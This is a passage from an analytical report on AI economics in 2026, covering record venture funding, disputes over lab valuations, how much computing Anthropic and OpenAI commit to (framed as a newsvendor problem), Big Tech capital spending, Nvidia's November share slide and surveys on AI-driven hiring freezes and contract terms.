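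*Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that worldwide funding in that half was a record $510 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of it, according to 虎嗅网, which is consistent with their announced rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion and $65 billion for Anthropic. Without those three rounds, AI still received about 70% of the remaining American funding, so the enthusiasm extends well beyond two companies.

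Venture money is concentrated in large rounds rather than spread across many small ones. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture money in the first half (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). In the first quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks received 73% of it. The third quarter had no round as large as OpenAI's, but 27 rounds of at least $1 billion still made up about a third of the worldwide total, which the accounting firm KPMG put at $170.9 billion (Financial News, 2026, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*). Over the first three quarters, the number of deals worldwide fell by 23%. A record year for venture funding therefore does little to help a claims startup raise $5 million.

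New fund managers have struggled as well. 虎嗅网 reports that the number of new funds was the lowest since 2011. For the first time in 20 years, newer managers finished raising more funds in New York than in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026). Newer managers usually have small funds, which can't buy a meaningful part of a lab that raises tens of billions.

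### Which bets fit a short timeline

Some investors respond to displacement risk by seeking companies whose potential returns are large enough to justify it. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three long-time Google researchers to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of its 43 staff. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial funding and often comes to a few million dollars.

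Discovery Loop hasn't disclosed a valuation or said much about what it will sell, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Dean writes that its agents have run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve its models and systems, and that a few companies have seen early results. He also says the staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but doesn't say how the company measured this. For now, investors are paying for the founders' records and a chance at a very large return. If their $1.2 billion bought a fifth of the company, it would have to be worth $60 billion for them to make ten times their money.

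Khosla Ventures, which led the round with Radical Ventures, also led the $7.5 million round for Ollie, the family assistant that shut down in November. Losing an investment of that size hardly matters to a large fund if one lab succeeds. More than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop, including Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. So investors don't have to believe AGI is close to back a new lab.

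Investors can bet on AI without picking the winning lab by funding companies that supply the labs. Crusoe, which builds data centres, raised $3.9 billion in the third quarter. These suppliers all depend on labs' spending on computing, so they would all suffer if labs cut back. By early December the rental price of chips was already falling, according to a report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

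Other suppliers sell tools for AI agents. Kernel, which runs web browsers for agents, raised $60 million at a $600 million valuation. Ora raised $75 million to adapt websites for agents. In its own research, Ora found that agents use 45 times as many tokens on sites built for people as on sites built for agents. That difference is a good reason to buy Ora's product now, but much of it would disappear if a model learned to use ordinary websites efficiently.

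Fast growth appeals to investors because it can bring the exit closer. Augment, which sells agents to freight companies, raised $100 million in December after reporting that its revenue had grown 20-fold since the start of the year. It didn't disclose the revenue itself, which matters because growing from $100,000 to $2 million is much easier than growing from $5 million to $100 million, and only the second would make an IPO realistic. Cursor shows both the risk and the appeal of betting on fast growth, since it lost its lead but still sold for $60 billion.

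TerraFirma has more protection from software competitors. It equips construction machines for remote operation and hires champion video-game players to run them. It raised $290 million at a $2.9 billion valuation, months after raising $100 million. A rival with a better AI model would still need a fleet of excavators. But physical businesses often need more money and time, and the table shows how much a long wait can cost even when the risk is low. Better AI could also let a competitor run the machines without human operators.

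### The dispute over private valuations

A private company's valuation is usually the price per share in its latest funding round multiplied by its total number of shares, the great majority of which were not sold in that round. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that AI labs' valuations have rested mainly on earlier valuations. In this account, a cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab spends the money on that company's computing. The next investors then start from the last price instead of making an independent estimate. Most investors would press a lab to spend less on computing, but a cloud company earns more when the lab spends more.

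The big funding rounds of 2026 fit part of this description. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, nearly three-quarters of it from two of OpenAI's suppliers, Amazon ($50 billion) and Nvidia ($30 billion). AI Founders (2026) reports that Microsoft, an earlier investor, booked $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in a single quarter, almost 11% of Microsoft's total.

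Prices of older startups also show that a private valuation can stay in place long after the optimism behind it has faded. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 trade at a 59.1% discount, according to Dina. At that discount, a startup that investors valued at $1 billion in 2021 would sell for about $410 million.

Anthropic's revenue growth is the main problem for Grogan's argument. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.6 billion, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier (up 1,127%), according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold, from $183 billion in September 2025 to $1.5 trillion at its IPO. Investors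 therefore paid about a third less for each dollar of revenue than they had 14 months before. If each round had simply marked up the last one, the price per dollar of revenue should have risen.

Fast revenue growth doesn't guarantee profits. Some of AI labs' revenue also comes from venture funding, because customers such as Cursor have paid for models while running at a loss. If investors stopped funding these customers, the labs would lose sales.

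Anthropic's IPO on November 19 let a much wider group of investors help set its price. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued it about 55% above its last private valuation, $965 billion in May. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on the first day, bringing the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. The higher public price is strong evidence against Grogan, who used Anthropic as the main example of an inflated private price. But the company sold only about 5% of itself, and first-day prices don't always last. SpaceX, for example, was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day in June and about $1.95 trillion by November.

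In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Some investors then reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling, and OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). OpenAI also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors paid in the first $11 billion on November 6.

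The widely repeated report that OpenAI had closed only about $11 billion of a planned $30 billion was accurate, but the round was still open. CNBC put the total at $15 billion on November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On December 1 the Financial Times put it at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

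Investors rejected OpenAI's first asking price, but those who took part accepted a valuation 47% above March's $852 billion. That is 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, so the price depends on years of further growth. OpenAI's revenue had grown 77% in a year, far more slowly than Anthropic's. Investors paid $11 billion for less than 1% of the company, and a financial adviser told the Financial Times that the deal had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. OpenAI now plans its own IPO for the first half of 2027, which will show what investors with no earlier stake to protect are willing to pay.

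## How much computing power should an AI company buy before demand arrives?

OpenAI and Anthropic will spend much of the money they raised in 2026 on computing power, and they have to order most of it before they know how much their customers will use. Dario Amodei has explained in unusual detail how he decides how much Anthropic should buy.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei explained in the February 2026 interview with Patel that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so in early 2026 he was choosing how much capacity Anthropic would have in 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that pace continued, it would be about $100 billion by December 2026 and ten times as much, or $1 trillion, a year later.

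A lab that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of computing a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed a five-year commitment, for a total of $5 trillion. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, the lab would be $200 billion short in the first year, and he said no hedge could save it. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the lab would have $250 billion, and a one-year delay would leave it with $100 billion.

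The $800 billion example exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the lab spends all its expected revenue on computing. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei assumed that a lab with $150 billion of revenue spends $100 billion on computing. At that ratio, a lab that expected $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of computing, and $800 billion of revenue would cover it. His conclusion still holds, because revenue of $250 billion or $100 billion would fall far short.

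Amodei gives even odds of a "country of geniuses" by early 2029, but buys much less computing power than that forecast seems to justify. He can hold both positions because the forecast is about when the technology will exist, while the bills fall due on fixed dates whether or not customers are paying yet. A model that designs a new drug earns nothing until someone has manufactured the drug and regulators have approved it. Even a large company that wants Claude Code has to take it through legal, security and compliance checks first. Amodei therefore settled on commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions, and accepted that Anthropic wouldn't be able to serve the full tenfold growth.

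### Patel's objection

Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real "country of geniuses" made up of AIs. If banks and drug companies were slow to use them, the AIs could start their own companies or work on better AI. A lab that bought $300 billion of computing a year would be at a disadvantage to a rival that bought $1 trillion.

Amodei conceded that the extra computing would bring some gain, but said that a lab that went bankrupt first could not benefit from it. He also pointed out that nobody could produce $10 trillion of computing by mid-2027. He argued that the industry is already buying the amount of computing his forecast implies. By his rough figures, it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would lead to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion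 to $4.5 trillion a year.

The industry total doesn't explain why Anthropic shouldn't have a bigger share. Patel also said that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue wouldn't reach trillions before 2030. We can't tell from his budget how fast he expects the technology to improve, because he would also have reason to buy less if he expected customers to adopt it slowly.

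### Balancing a shortage against a surplus

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Another dollar of capacity is worth buying as long as the profit it might earn, multiplied by the chance that customers need it, exceeds the money it might waste, multiplied by the chance that they don't. The best purchase is therefore the one at which

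chance that demand is met = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

In Amodei's simplified model, $50 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue. For each dollar of capacity a lab needs but hasn't bought, it loses $3 of revenue and saves $1 of cost, so it forgoes $2 of profit. Each dollar of unused capacity wastes $1. To maximize expected profit, the lab should buy enough to have a 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds, chance of meeting all demand.

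Suppose a lab thinks the computing power its customers will need next year is equally likely to cost any amount from $20 billion to $80 billion. By this rule it should buy $60 billion worth, which is more than the average forecast of $50 billion. Suppose it has also committed $50 billion to computing power for research, as in Amodei's model, and will go bankrupt if it loses more than the $30 billion it has in the bank.

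| Computing bought for customers | Chance of meeting all demand | Average profit | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 33% | $20 billion | None |
| $50 billion | 50% | $27.5 billion | 6% |
| $60 billion | 67% | $30 billion | 11% |
| $70 billion | 83% | $27.5 billion | 17% |

Buying $50 billion of computing power instead of $60 billion lowers the lab's average profit by only $2.5 billion and halves its chance of bankruptcy. The more value bankruptcy would destroy, the less the lab should buy. If the lab's future is worth $90 billion, the best purchase is $50 billion. If it is worth $180 billion or more, the lab should buy only $40 billion, even though it will probably have to turn customers away.

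The gap between the two answers is much wider when demand is more uncertain. If demand could be anywhere from $10 billion to $90 billion, under the simple rule the lab should buy slightly more computing, about $63 billion. But the most it can buy without any risk of bankruptcy falls from $40 billion to $10 billion. A lab with a large cash reserve can act on such an uncertain forecast because it can survive losses that would bankrupt a poorer lab.

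Labs can also use spare capacity to train and test models. If each dollar of spare computing produces research worth 50 cents, the lab loses only 50 cents on it. The ratio then rises to 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, and the purchase in the first example rises from $60 billion to $68 billion. Amodei describes something similar in practice. A lab chooses its total capacity first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research.

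However, research doesn't bring in revenue this year, so it justifies a bigger purchase only at a lab that could survive the shortfall. Each extra dollar spent on research computing is also worth less than the last. Amodei expects that raising research from 50% to 70% of a lab's computing capacity would improve its model only slightly.

The same rule leads to a very different answer for the claims startup. Suppose a lab offers it 20% off for committing to a volume of model use in advance. For each dollar of use at full price, the startup misses a 20-cent discount if it commits to too little and wastes 80 cents if it commits to too much. The ratio is 20%, so it should commit only to the volume it is 80% sure to need. The startup can always buy more tokens at full price, whereas a lab that runs out of data centres may have to wait a year or more for new ones.

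### What happened to Anthropic's bet

Anthropic grew faster in early 2026 than Amodei had planned for. In February he had guessed that growth would slow somewhat that year. Even if revenue had kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in January, it would have reached an annualised total of at most $26 billion by the end of May. Anthropic put the figure at $47 billion that month, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

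Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, followed on October 26. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the filing shows revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. Amodei had told Patel that labs make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it, which would imply that Anthropic had bought too little computing power.

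In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the US. By October 2026, it had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. Most customers pay by use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 2% of its October cloud commitments.

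Anthropic has some protection if demand falls short. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and it can leave at least one of its large contracts at short notice. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a deal to rent SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. The full term would cost up to $45 billion, but if demand collapsed, Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice. SpaceX can leave just as quickly, so Anthropic can't count on having the capacity.

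Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. The quarter's annualised revenue of $67 billion is still well above the $42 billion that tenfold growth from January would have produced by mid-August. But growth of 45% a quarter is only 4.4-fold a year, below the fivefold rate that Amodei said would bankrupt a lab that had planned on tenfold. At that pace, annualised revenue would be about $430 billion in the last quarter of 2027. A lab that had ordered $1 trillion of computing a year in early 2026 would therefore be heading for bankruptcy, despite very rapid growth in the first half of the year.

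### Better methods and the need for chips

Amodei's model also wrongly assumed that customers and research would each take about half of Anthropic's computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, so research took about 80% of the total. Anthropic could afford this because each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80, far more than the $3 in Amodei's model.

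That return had risen quickly because revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.35-fold. A year earlier, by the same figures, each dollar spent serving customers brought in about $1.14. Under the newsvendor rule, the 2025 figures give a ratio of 12%, which would have favored buying very little computing, and the 2026 figures give 85%. A lab therefore has to guess its future profit margin as well as future demand, and either guess can be badly wrong. If competition halved Anthropic's prices, for example, the ratio would fall to about 71%.

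More efficient software may explain part of the improvement, because it lets the same chips answer more requests. Better methods also matter for training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. He added that outsiders usually overestimate the computing used to train them.

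A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Anthropic's spending on research computing in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 70 such runs. Most of it probably went to experiments and models that the public never saw. This fits Kaplan's view that computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final training of a leading model needs relatively little of it.

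If researchers find a method that triples what each chip can do, a lab that bought cautiously can catch up without new data centres, but one that bought heavily may be left with idle chips unless lower costs attract three times as much use. So far demand has grown fast enough to use the extra capacity, but a lab that signs a contract starting in 2028 is relying on demand to keep up through two more years of better methods. Labs should therefore be more cautious about distant commitments than about next year's.

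### OpenAI and the largest technology companies

OpenAI made much larger commitments relative to its revenue than Anthropic did. In November 2025, Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times the annualised revenue of just over $20 billion that the company expected to reach by the end of that year. Anthropic's $750 billion is about 11 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Altman's figure is a year old, and OpenAI may have changed some of its contracts since. OpenAI's annualised revenue has also grown to $50 billion, but that is less than it had projected, so it depends more than Anthropic does on investors to pay for its capacity.

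The largest technology companies can take bigger risks because they have other businesses to pay the bills. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the planned capital expenditure of five of them for 2026, using the top of each range:

| Company | Planned capital expenditure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $205 billion |
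| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $145 billion |
| SpaceX | $88 billion |
| Total | $828 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have all raised their spending plans since February, when Fortune reported figures of $200 billion, $185 billion and $135 billion. The spending has become a strain even for these companies. All except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they spent on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value on October 30, partly because of worries about this spending.

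Commitments for later years are even larger. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. The count includes $1.3 trillion of future leases, some lasting 30 years, and some spending unrelated to data centres. Morgan Stanley found a similar $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two totals overlap, so they should not be added together.

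Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the AI build-out to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* points out that the earlier build-out cost a fraction as much. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because a cloud company can rent spare servers to other customers or use them for its own products, so a surplus costs it less than it would cost a lab. But that only helps if one customer buys less than expected, because in a general slump every cloud company would have spare servers.

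Labs and cloud companies also depend on each other's forecasts. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, and these companies are building data centres partly to supply it. Anthropic's commitments and its suppliers' plans therefore depend on the same expected demand. If insurers and banks use less AI than Anthropic expects, its suppliers could lose their biggest customer just as they finish the data centres.

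A company with a shortfall can survive by borrowing, but lenders have become more cautious. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). If a lab is counting on new loans to cover a year of weak demand, that weak demand may also scare off lenders.

### Nvidia's bad November

Nvidia sells most of the chips that these companies are buying, so investors watch it for signs that demand is weakening. In November 2026 its shares fell sharply for other reasons. On November 12, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns* that Huang had resigned as chief executive and that finance chief Colette Kress had taken over temporarily. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator,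 was investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

On November 20, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia, and the company's shares fell 14% that day. The shares had lost $2.6 trillion of value in seven weeks, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The investigation is at an early stage, may not lead to charges and isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

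Nvidia's sales showed no sign of falling demand. On November 17 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.84 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). Sales to data centres had more than doubled in a year, and the company forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter. But labs and cloud companies placed those orders because they expected future customers, so Nvidia's sales would stay high for a while even if AI use were already lower than expected.

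The SEC's investigation could make Nvidia's figures harder to interpret. Reports of the investigation point to a change in how the company reports revenue by location. It used to go by billing address, and $104 billion had come through Singapore by the time it switched to the location of each customer's headquarters. If the new figures misrepresent who is buying the chips, AI companies would know less about how much capacity their rivals are adding. A lab deciding what to order for 2028 can learn more from its own customers' use and renewals than from Nvidia's sales or share price.

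## How do other companies change hiring, purchasing and contracts in anticipation of better AI?

Most companies use AI without building it, and they anticipate better AI when they decide whether to replace an employee who leaves or how long a software contract should run. Survey estimates differ on how many companies have already changed their hiring, but in most of these surveys managers expect much larger effects than they have seen so far.

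### Jobs lost to AI and jobs lost to forecasts

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims reviewers and 15 leave in a year. It might not replace them because it has installed an agent that does 15% of the work. Or it might have no working agent but freeze hiring because its managers expect to have one soon, in which case each remaining reviewer has to handle about 18% more claims. The payroll shows 85 reviewers either way, so researchers have to ask managers why they didn't hire.

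Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that almost 60% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains from AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. The survey seems to be the one behind Davenport and Srinivasan's January 2026 Harvard Business Review article on layoffs made because of AI's potential.

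HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* gives the second figure as 90%. A possible explanation is that 60% cut staff and 90% either cut staff or slowed hiring. This would fit the title of the Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), since thirty times 2% is 60%. The ratio also seems to compare large cuts with cuts of any size, which would exaggerate the contrast. The institute's research partner, Scaled Agile, sells management training, and the report concludes that companies that train their staff do better.

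*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), surveyed a much larger sample of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. The executives estimated AI's effect on employment at their own firms over the past three years and the next three, choosing from five answers that ranged from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

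More than 90% reported no effect on jobs so far. For the next three years, 63% expected none, 18% expected a small fall and 8% a large one. The average expected fall was 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. This average counts every large change as 7.5%, so it is too low if many of the 8% are planning drastic cuts. It also leaves out jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

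Some of the British executives who expected employment to fall predicted that about two-thirds of the fall would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If almost 60% of companies had held back hiring because of AI, far more than 10% should have reported an effect on employment. Company size may explain part of the gap, because larger firms expect deeper cuts. The NBER paper is the better guide to ordinary companies. Its US and British panels don't pay their members, and staff at the Atlanta Federal Reserve verify the American members' identities. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of similar groups were impostors.

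Both surveys rely on what executives say, and their stated reasons may not be the real ones. In a December 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, reported by HR Dive, 59% said their companies presented layoffs or slower hiring as AI-driven because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to money problems. Some hiring freezes that executives attribute to AI are therefore probably ordinary cost cutting.

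### The people companies never hired

The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the policy group RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall consists mostly of workers whom companies never hired.

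This fits the British executives' plans, but it can't prove that AI is the cause. The 1.5 million is the gap from a trend line, and anything that has changed since 2019 could have contributed to it. The study mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A company that hired too many people in 2021 had good reason to stop recruiting in 2023, regardless of what it expected from AI.

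Job advertisements are more suggestive. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings barely changed across the whole economy, but was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely. Some of those industries, such as technology, also hired heavily during the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of AI and pandemic hiring either.

The NBER survey also suggests that AI explains little of the gap in white-collar jobs. US executives estimated that AI had lowered employment at their firms by an average of 0.09% over three years. Across 31.9 million white-collar jobs, that would be a loss of about 29,000, or 2% of the gap. The estimate may be too low, because executives may overlook vacancies that nobody proposed and AI has improved since they answered. But even an effect ten times larger would explain only about a fifth of the gap.

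Demand for office workers then picked up in October 2026. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the US added that month, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services also led a rise in job openings, which reached their highest rate since May 2024. The hiring rate held steady, so companies were advertising more jobs but not yet filling them faster. One month can't overturn a three-year trend, but it is some evidence against the view that companies have stopped hiring office workers for good.

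### What managers expected and what happened

In mid-2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In the next survey, only 14% reported that it had (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change of respondents doesn't explain the gap. Still, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as the previous group, about 17% will see one.

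Profits have also lagged behind expectations. In the survey, 37% of organisations attributed at least some operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of their profit to it and also called its value significant. Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. When a reviewer at an insurer finishes a file an hour early, profit rises only if the insurer uses that hour to settle another claim or pays for fewer hours.

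AI use is growing, but the measured level depends heavily on the survey question. The US Census Bureau found that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cites Census figures showing about a quarter a year later. In the NBER survey, 78% of American firms used AI, but that survey counted robotics and older machine learning as well as chatbots. The executives surveyed used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average. For a startup selling to insurers, the 78% is a poor guide to how many are ready to buy.

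Yotzov and colleagues defend the AI forecasts of the executives they surveyed by showing that members of their panels predict their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. But sales and employment are familiar quantities, and the AI forecasts cover three years. McKinsey's respondents were far off after one year. The British forecasts are also unstable, since the expected three-year job loss grew from 0.8% to 1.4% in less than a year.

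In public, chief executives are more optimistic about hiring than McKinsey's respondents. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that in a KPMG survey of chief executives at large US companies, 9% planned to cut staff in 2026 because of their AI investments and 55% expected AI to increase hiring. McKinsey's respondents come from all levels of their organisations, and they forecast total headcount, which can fall without any layoffs. Chief executives also have more reason than middle managers to reassure staff.

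| Survey | Respondents | Reported so far | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on AI Institute | 1,006 senior executives, 11 countries | 2% made large cuts because of AI in use | Almost 60% had already cut or frozen hiring in anticipation |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, four countries | Over 90% saw no effect on jobs in three years | 26% expect AI to reduce jobs in the next three years |
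| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | 14% saw AI reduce headcount in a year | 39% expect it to in the next year |
| KPMG | Chief executives of large US companies | Not covered | 9% planned AI-related cuts in 2026 |

Averages also hide changes in who gets hired. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of US executives, found little sign of overall job losses in the near term. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest gains. Routine clerical jobs were declining and relative demand for skilled technical workers was rising, so a company can freeze hiring in its claims department while competing for engineers.

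Companies that cut staff early don't seem to have earned more as a result. The research firm Gartner found that 80% of the companies it surveyed had reduced their workforce, but the reductions didn't correlate with higher returns (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs with company accounts and millions of employee reviews. They argue that layoffs turn the remaining staff against AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the best predictors of whether it makes a firm more productive. Their evidence for this is suggestive at best, because struggling companies may be more likely to have both layoffs and unhappy staff.

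The payments company Klarna had to reverse some of its early cuts to customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that it had cut customer-service costs too far, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The assistant did answer customers, and Klarna kept it, but the company had misjudged quality, which is harder to see in a budget than the number of chats handled.

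### Contract length and the right to change models

A company that expects better AI next year has a reason to avoid a long software contract, but it usually has to pay more for a short one. Suppose an insurer can rent the claims startup's software for $100,000 a year, or sign for three years at $80,000 a year. Renewing every year is cheaper only if the price falls by more than about 22% a year. If each of the two renewals also costs $10,000 in legal and security checks, the price has to fall by about 30% a year.

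The cost of running a model may well fall that fast, but model fees are only part of what a software company charges, so the long contract will often be the better deal on price alone. The stronger argument for a short contract is that a much better product may appear in the second year, or the insurer may need far fewer subscriptions by then. It can get some of the same protection from a three-year contract that lets it reduce the number of users each year.

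Companies rarely publish their contract terms, so it is hard to tell whether contracts are generally getting shorter. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice, while Salesforce says it has lengthened its contracts.

The right to change models can benefit either side. The startup wants to be able to switch to a cheaper model without asking permission. The insurer may want to require a better model when one comes out, but it may also want to block a change, because it has tested and approved the current model and a new one may make different mistakes. Changing models can take weeks of engineering, so a contract that lets the insurer demand every new release would be expensive for the startup.

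Both sides can avoid much of this conflict if the contract specifies results instead of naming a model. The startup could promise that any new model will pass at least 58 of the 60 tests on dates and amounts, and give the insurer 30 days to run its own tests before switching. If the new model fails, the insurer could end the contract without a penalty. The startup shouldn't promise to keep the old model available indefinitely, because it rents the model from a lab that may withdraw it.

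Some companies now write software themselves instead of buying it. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology and 19% in insurance, or about eight of 40 insurance respondents. Because a single feature was enough to count, these shares don't measure how many companies replaced large systems, such as an insurer's claims system.

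Building software also has running costs, because coding agents use many tokens. About a fifth of all respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The companies that earned the most from AI were more likely than others to build software instead of buying it, but they were also about three times as likely to say costs had limited their use of coding agents.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

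Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a contract whose terms depended on AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Those rights covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI, which stood to gain from that decision, could therefore end Microsoft's access to new models just as they became most valuable.

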